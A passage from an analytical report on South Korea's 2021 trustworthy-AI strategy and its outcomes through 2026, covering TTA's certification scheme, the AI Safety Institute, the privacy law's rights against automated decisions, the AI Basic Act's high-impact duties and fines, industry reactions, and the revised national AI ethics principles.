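TTA justified this approach in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, under *Guidelines for Development of Trustworthy AI*, by arguing that developers had plenty of principles but no technical reference for carrying them out. In *Trends of Artificial Intelligence Product Certification Programs*, TTA researchers Shin, Kwak and colleagues (2023) compared four schemes from the engineering association IEEE, the World Economic Forum, the French laboratory and the Korean Standards Association. They found that assessors mostly agreed on the test items with the client. They wanted an international standard so that certificates would mean the same thing and countries could recognise each other's.

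A fixed list of questions partly achieves this. It also covers what tests of a finished product can easily miss, such as where the data came from, whether the system keeps logs, and who receives an alert when it fails. If a tester finds that an interview service gives women lower scores but cannot tell why, the developer's records could show the reason.

However, each developer using the list picks its own measure of bias and its own limit, so two interview services could both answer yes despite very different gaps between men and women. Shin and colleagues found much the same problem in the other schemes. For the Korean Standards Association's certificate, one of the four, a testing company does check performance figures such as accuracy and the share of relevant cases that a model finds. Yun reports a task completion rate of about 87 per cent for KT's model, but that figure comes from a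 separate benchmark.

A CAT certificate is reasonable evidence that a company has organised its work well, but weak evidence of how its product behaves unless the assessors also test the product.

South Korea's government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2024 to research AI safety, evaluate models and cooperate with other countries, according to Asia Economy. The institute was not part of the 2021 strategy. Its staff test the behaviour of recent Korean and foreign models directly, looking for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action by AI agents, as reported by 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*.

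A model that passes these tests because it is no help to hackers may still mark down job applicants who stammer. Private testers come closer to checking for that kind of problem. 정 also visited Selectstar, a company that examines AI services already in use at other firms, partly by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail. Its chief executive had been on the panel that discussed TTA's draft guidebook in 2021.

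### The platform, research, checklists and courses

Much less is known about the strategy's other promises to developers. TTA's consulting service covers part of the planned help for small firms, and the AI Safety Institute has a platform for evaluating models. It is unclear whether the online tests planned for AI Hub ever opened, and there is no sign of the voluntary disclosure scheme. Companies such as Muhayu and KT have announced their certificates, but a company that fails certification has little reason to announce it.

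No results could be found from the new research projects on explainability, fairness and robustness. They were due to run until the end of 2026, so final results may still come. An older project on automatically detecting weaknesses in AI security, with funding of 4.65 billion won, was due to continue until 2027. In its October 2023 plan, the ministry gave a figure of 22 billion won for next-generation generative AI from 2022 to 2027. Daum News does not explain how this relates to the 65 billion won in the strategy.

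KISDI's Moon Aram presented the draft checklist at the November 2021 seminar as a tool for planners and managers. It is unclear how many companies used it or whether TTA made it part of the CAT criteria, as the government had suggested. The checklist's basis has since changed, with the South Korean government's ethics principles of August 2026 covering concerns including excessive dependence on AI, fair payment for creative work used in training, and the effects on future generations.

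Byun Sunyong of Seoul National University of Education and Jo Seongeun of KISDI presented a draft education framework at the same seminar, with learning goals and guidance on teaching and assessment. It is unclear whether the planned teaching materials reached schools by the 2025 target, or how many developers and members of the public took the courses planned for them.

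## How the strategy's proposals for high-risk AI fared in law, 2021 to 2026

Unlike TTA's guidebook and certificates, the strategy's proposals for high-risk AI required legislation, and they ended up in two laws. An amended privacy law gave people rights against fully automated decisions in March 2024. The AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and created a legal category of high-impact AI, a duty to notify users and other duties for companies.

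### Rights against automated decisions

The strategy cited the draft Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act but did not originate it, because the government had announced the privacy bill containing it four months earlier. Shin & Kim's *개인정보 보호법 제2차 개정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2023) reports that the National Assembly passed the amendment on 27 February 2023. It became Act No. 19234 on 14 March, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023). The government approved the implementing decree on 6 March 2024, and the article took effect on 15 March.

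Article 37-2 covers decisions made entirely by automated processing of personal data. People subject to such a decision can ask for an explanation or a review, and they can refuse the decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties. (The English text in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision* uses "objection" where the Korean word means refusal.) The company must then stop applying the decision, have a human redo it, or explain it, unless it has a good reason not to.

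The right to refuse does not apply if the company based its decision on the person's consent, a contract or a specific legal provision, and had made clear that software would decide. Employers and banks can usually cite consent or a contract, so most people will probably have only the rights to explanation and review.

If an employer lets interview software reject applicants without human involvement, a rejected applicant can demand the reasons and ask for a review under Article 37-2. But if a recruiter reads the software's report and then decides, the decision is no longer fully automated, so the article does not apply. An applicant would struggle to find out how much thought the recruiter gave the decision.

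The article also excludes automatic decisions that administrative authorities make under a separate law on public administration. But it applies however risky the AI is, so it covers some systems that the strategy would not have called high-risk. In May 2024 South Korea's privacy regulator published draft rules on how companies must respond to each kind of request.

### The AI Basic Act

A general law on AI took longer. The law firm Hwawoo reported that an AI bill introduced in 2022 had lapsed, and counted ten new bills in the next parliament by October 2024. Another bill from the earlier parliament would have set out users' rights, protected them from high-risk AI and created a mediation procedure for disputes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability*.

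The new parliament merged 19 bills into one and passed it on 26 December 2024, a few weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* describes the support as overwhelming and bipartisan. The government promulgated the act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, three weeks after the strategy's last year ended.

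An AI system is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and somebody uses it in a listed area. The English translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) gives ten areas:

- energy supply
- drinking water production
- health care systems
- medical devices
- nuclear safety
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
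- judgements with a large effect on individual rights, such as hiring and loan assessments
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- student assessment up to secondary school

The government can add more areas by decree. Both conditions must hold, so a program that schedules hospital cleaning would probably not count, although it operates in health care. A self-driving car, the strategy's example of high risk, would very probably count. A chatbot for small talk is in none of the areas, but the act also regulates generative AI, and a company offering a chatbot built on generative AI must tell users that it is.

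Under the duty of notice in Article 31, a company must tell users in advance that a product or service relies on high-impact or generative AI. However, the act defines a user as someone who receives the product or service, and an "affected person" as someone whose life, safety or basic rights the product or service significantly affects. As with the guidebook's item on explanations, the user of interview software could be the employer, and the applicant only an affected person. The vendor could then meet the duty by telling the employer, who already knows, leaving many of the people who most need notice without it.

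Article 3 contains a general principle that affected people should be able to get a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. The act sets no procedure for applying this principle and no fine for breaching it.

### What companies have to do

Article 34 sets out the main duties for high-impact AI. A company must manage risks, prepare a way to explain results and the main criteria behind them, protect users, have people supervise the system, and keep documents showing the measures it took. The duty to explain applies only as far as technically possible and includes an outline of the training data.

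The decree requires companies to publish the main points of their risk management, explanation and user protection measures, excluding trade secrets, and the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system. Companies must also keep evidence of these measures for five years. These requirements go considerably further than the voluntary disclosure the strategy proposed.

A company that builds a service on someone else's system can rely on the developer's measures if it does not significantly change the system's function. But a company that builds a general-purpose model into a hiring tool takes on the developer's duties itself.

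Only the general terms of the duties are binding. The minister can issue detailed technical rules, but under Article 34 can only recommend that companies follow them. The new law is weaker on this point than Article 21 of the older Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which makes the minister's standards compulsory.

Fines under Article 43 are low. The maximum is 30 million won (about $20,000), less than a third of what the privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab over the chatbot Iruda. The Ministry of Science and ICT can fine a company for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A company that neglects its risk management could therefore be fined only after disobeying such an order. In November 2025, ministry officials promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

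### The proposals and their outcomes

The table compares the main proposals of 2021 with the law in 2026. "PIPA" is the Personal Information Protection Act.

| Proposal of 2021 | Law in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A category of high-risk AI | High-impact AI, AI Basic Act, Article 2 | Adopted under a new name |
| Notice to users | AI Basic Act, Article 31 | Adopted and extended to generative AI |
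| Right to refuse | PIPA, Article 37-2 | Moved to another law, with a wide exception |
| Right to an explanation | PIPA, Article 37-2; company duty in AI Basic Act, Article 34 | Mostly moved to another law |
| Right to object | Right to request a review, PIPA, Article 37-2 | Moved to another law |
| Impact assessment by the state | Companies should try to assess effects on basic rights, AI Basic Act, Article 35 | Weakened |
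| State certificate for sensitive fields | Support for private certification, AI Basic Act, Article 30 | Dropped |
| Public purchasing preference for certified products | AI Basic Act, Article 30 | Adopted for high-impact AI |

In 2021 the government promised only to study several of the dropped proposals, including all three individual rights and the state certificate, so dropping them did not break a promise.

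The proposal for impact assessments changed the most. The government had planned to assess influential services itself, but Article 35 requires companies only to make an effort to assess their own high-impact products. Public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to assessed products, which gives companies a commercial reason to carry out assessments.

Article 30 keeps certification voluntary, as the strategy had proposed. The ministry can support verification and certification by private bodies, companies should try to obtain them before offering high-impact AI, and public bodies must give certified products priority. The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* describes the certification as led by the private sector. CAT fits this description, but the article does not name it or any other certificate.

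### How much of the law came from the strategy

Much of the act resembles the strategy, but legislators may not have taken those parts from it. They worked from 19 bills, and the EU's AI Act, which was already in force, contained the same basic ideas. The Korean and EU laws both single out AI used in hiring, credit and education. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) points out that the Korean system of categories is simpler. Most Korean duties apply to a single category, while the EU's vary across four levels of risk.

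The clearest link to the strategy is in the South Korean government's guideline on the duties in Article 34. The ministry names TTA's guidebook as one of three main sources, alongside NIST's risk framework and the EU AI Act. It chose the guidebook because it gives practical instructions, suits Korean industry and builds on the Ethics Standards. A table then matches the legal duties with the guidebook's requirements:

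| Duty in Article 34 | Matching subjects in TTA's guidebook |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Risk planning, governance, information about the service |
| Explanation | Details and sources of data, description of the model |
| User protection | Test planning, defences against attacks, safe mode and alerts |
| Human supervision | Safe mode and alerts |
| Documents | Traceability and records of changes |

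The strategy thus led to the guidebook, which in turn led to the official guideline on a binding act. This influence was on the guideline, which has no legal force, rather than on the act.

The matching table does not include the guidebook's requirements on bias in data, models and interfaces, which are its most detailed advice on fairness, one of the strategy's five attributes. These requirements have no direct counterpart in the five duties, which do not mention discrimination. A company could still treat bias as one of the risks it has to manage, and the ministry matched other parts of the EU law that deal with fair and representative data.

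The ministry also went beyond the guidebook. For example, companies using an open-source model often cannot inspect how the developer trained it, so the ministry advises them to test inputs and outputs, including by red-teaming, and to follow security updates from the model's community. The guideline also calls for companies to set up a procedure for users to object to a decision and have a human expert review it. This is close to the right to object proposed in 2021, but it is only advice.

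### The dispute over binding rules

The strategy had mostly avoided conflict by keeping its measures voluntary. After parliament imposed duties, technology companies focused on who and what the law covered. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, objected that the act and the draft decree used "AI business operator" too broadly and inconsistently. It wanted separate duties for developers, who build a system, and deployers, who put it into a service. It also wanted "user" to mean the person who ultimately receives the service.

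That last request might have unexpected consequences for companies. If an applicant counted as the final recipient of an AI job interview, someone would have to notify the applicant as well as the employer.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticized the act's "broad definitions" and "blunt regulatory triggers". It recommended narrowing the definition of an AI system so that the law would cover only systems that create new governance problems. Korean companies had more mixed views, according to *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (2025), from the free-market institute CFE. They welcomed a clearer legal framework and government support but feared that the vague term "high-impact" could cover too much.

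Civil society groups were more worried about the people AI systems are used to assess. A collection on AI in South Korea from APC (2025), an international network that campaigns on digital rights, includes a chapter on the controversy over the act. Another chapter examines welfare systems that monitor older people's health or look for benefit fraud. It criticizes how these systems handle privacy and consent, and calls for proper regulation and safeguards.

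The two Korean laws leave a gap in the welfare example. A system that helps a public body decide who qualifies for a benefit could well be high-impact, and its provider would have duties under Article 34 of the AI Basic Act. But that Act gives the claimant no individual right to refuse the decision, and Article 37-2 of the privacy law excludes automatic administrative decisions. Claimants would have to rely on the ordinary ways of challenging a public body's decision.

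양승엽 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on AI and social security, concluded that the AI Basic Act combines the European emphasis on rights with the American emphasis on industry, but leans towards industry. For protection of the individual, 양 pointed to Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act. This seems right, because the AI Basic Act mainly regulates how companies organise their work, and a person who wants to challenge a particular decision has to rely on other laws.

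The ministry responded to the companies mainly by giving them time and advice. It consulted on the draft decree from 12 November to 22 December 2025, promised the grace period, and offered help with compliance. Ten days before the act took effect, Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported growing calls to start debating amendments immediately, on the grounds that legislators had written the law before they fully understood how industries would use AI.

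The industry's most convincing objection is that the law is vague, because a company needs to know whether it has duties before it can carry them out. The claim that the law is a heavy burden is less convincing while the largest fine is about $20,000 and the ministry isn't imposing any fines.

### The first year in force

Companies' questions suggest that they are unsure how the act applies. By September 2026 the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries about the act. Of these, 212 (46 per cent) concerned transparency and 117 (25 per cent) concerned whether a system was high-impact, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). The figures do not show how many companies broke the rules or how many made no enquiry.

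Many of the transparency questions were about labels on AI-generated content, which the strategy had not proposed. The ministry's guidance lets companies choose between a visible label and an invisible one, such as machine-readable data in the file. Even companies that choose an invisible label must tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. A lawyer told 조 that model developers should have the duty to label, since they are technically able to add invisible marks. In September a parliamentary committee was considering an amendment to divide the labelling duties between developers and the companies that use their models.

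A company must first review for itself whether its system is high-impact, and can then ask the minister to confirm if it is unsure. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, argued that people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant" impact. He wanted parliament or the government to set the criteria in binding rules instead of leaving them to ministerial notices.

Parliament amended the act before it took effect. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) dates the vote to 30 December 2025, while DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* dates it to 31 December. The government promulgated the amendment on 20 January 2026. It reorganised the national AI committee, defined training data, created a legal basis for AI research institutes and encouraged public bodies to adopt AI. Most of these changes promote the industry and don't change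 the duties for high-impact AI.

The detailed rules for the amendment took effect on 21 July 2026. They let the minister confirm that a product or service uses AI, so that public bodies can give it priority. From August, suppliers with this confirmation could get extra points in some tenders and easier access to certain framework contracts, according to NewsTomato's *AI기본법 2막…규제 넘어 K-AI 생태계 키운다* (2026). Software suppliers could also be exempt from showing a record of earlier deliveries.

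The confirmation scheme rewards the use of AI, whereas the purchasing preference that the strategy proposed would have rewarded certified trustworthiness. Even a biased AI interview service could qualify for confirmation. Article 30 still gives certified products priority when a public body wants high-impact AI, but the confirmation scheme is broader and its benefits are more specific. A small supplier might reasonably spend its money on getting the confirmation and skip the certificate.

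### New ethics principles

Article 27 of the AI Basic Act provides for national ethics principles, and the government used it to replace the Ethics Standards of 2020. A nine-member advisory committee and an eight-member drafting group worked on a text from December 2025 to April 2026, according to Digital Today. The ministry and KISDI published the draft on 28 May and accepted comments until 8 July, a period of about six weeks, compared with less than four in 2020. The Asia Business Daily's *Draft of National AI Ethics Principles Unveiled* reports that the draft continued the intent of the 2020 text and reflected the new law.

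The government made substantial changes before issuing the final version, dated 21 August 2026.

| | Draft, May 2026 | Final text, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Human dignity; common good of society; trustworthiness of technology | Human dignity; common good of society; sustainability of humanity |
| Principles | Human autonomy; privacy; fairness and inclusiveness; sustainability; safety; transparency | Human-centredness; privacy; fairness and inclusiveness; accountability; safety; reliability; transparency |

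Trustworthiness (*신뢰성*) was the main idea of the 2021 strategy and one of the draft's three values. In the final text, the same Korean word refers to a single, narrower principle, which the South Korean government translates as "reliability". Under this principle, an AI system should perform steadily, for its intended purpose and within the permissions people have given it. Safety, fairness and transparency, which the strategy treated as parts of trustworthiness, are separate principles.

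The narrower principle is also more demanding in one respect, because it calls for AI developers and users to set a minimum level of performance suited to the system's purpose and keep the system above it. TTA's 2023 guidebook has no such general requirement. Each company would still choose its own minimum, but an assessor could at least compare the system's performance with a number.

The new text also treats affected people better than the law does. Its explanation of transparency provides that affected people, as well as users, should be able to know that AI is in use. This would include a job applicant even if the employer were the only "user". The principles also call for practical remedies when AI causes harm, and for companies with more resources and influence to take more responsibility.

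The government describes the principles as voluntary norms that do not replace legislation. It did not say which principle takes priority when they conflict.
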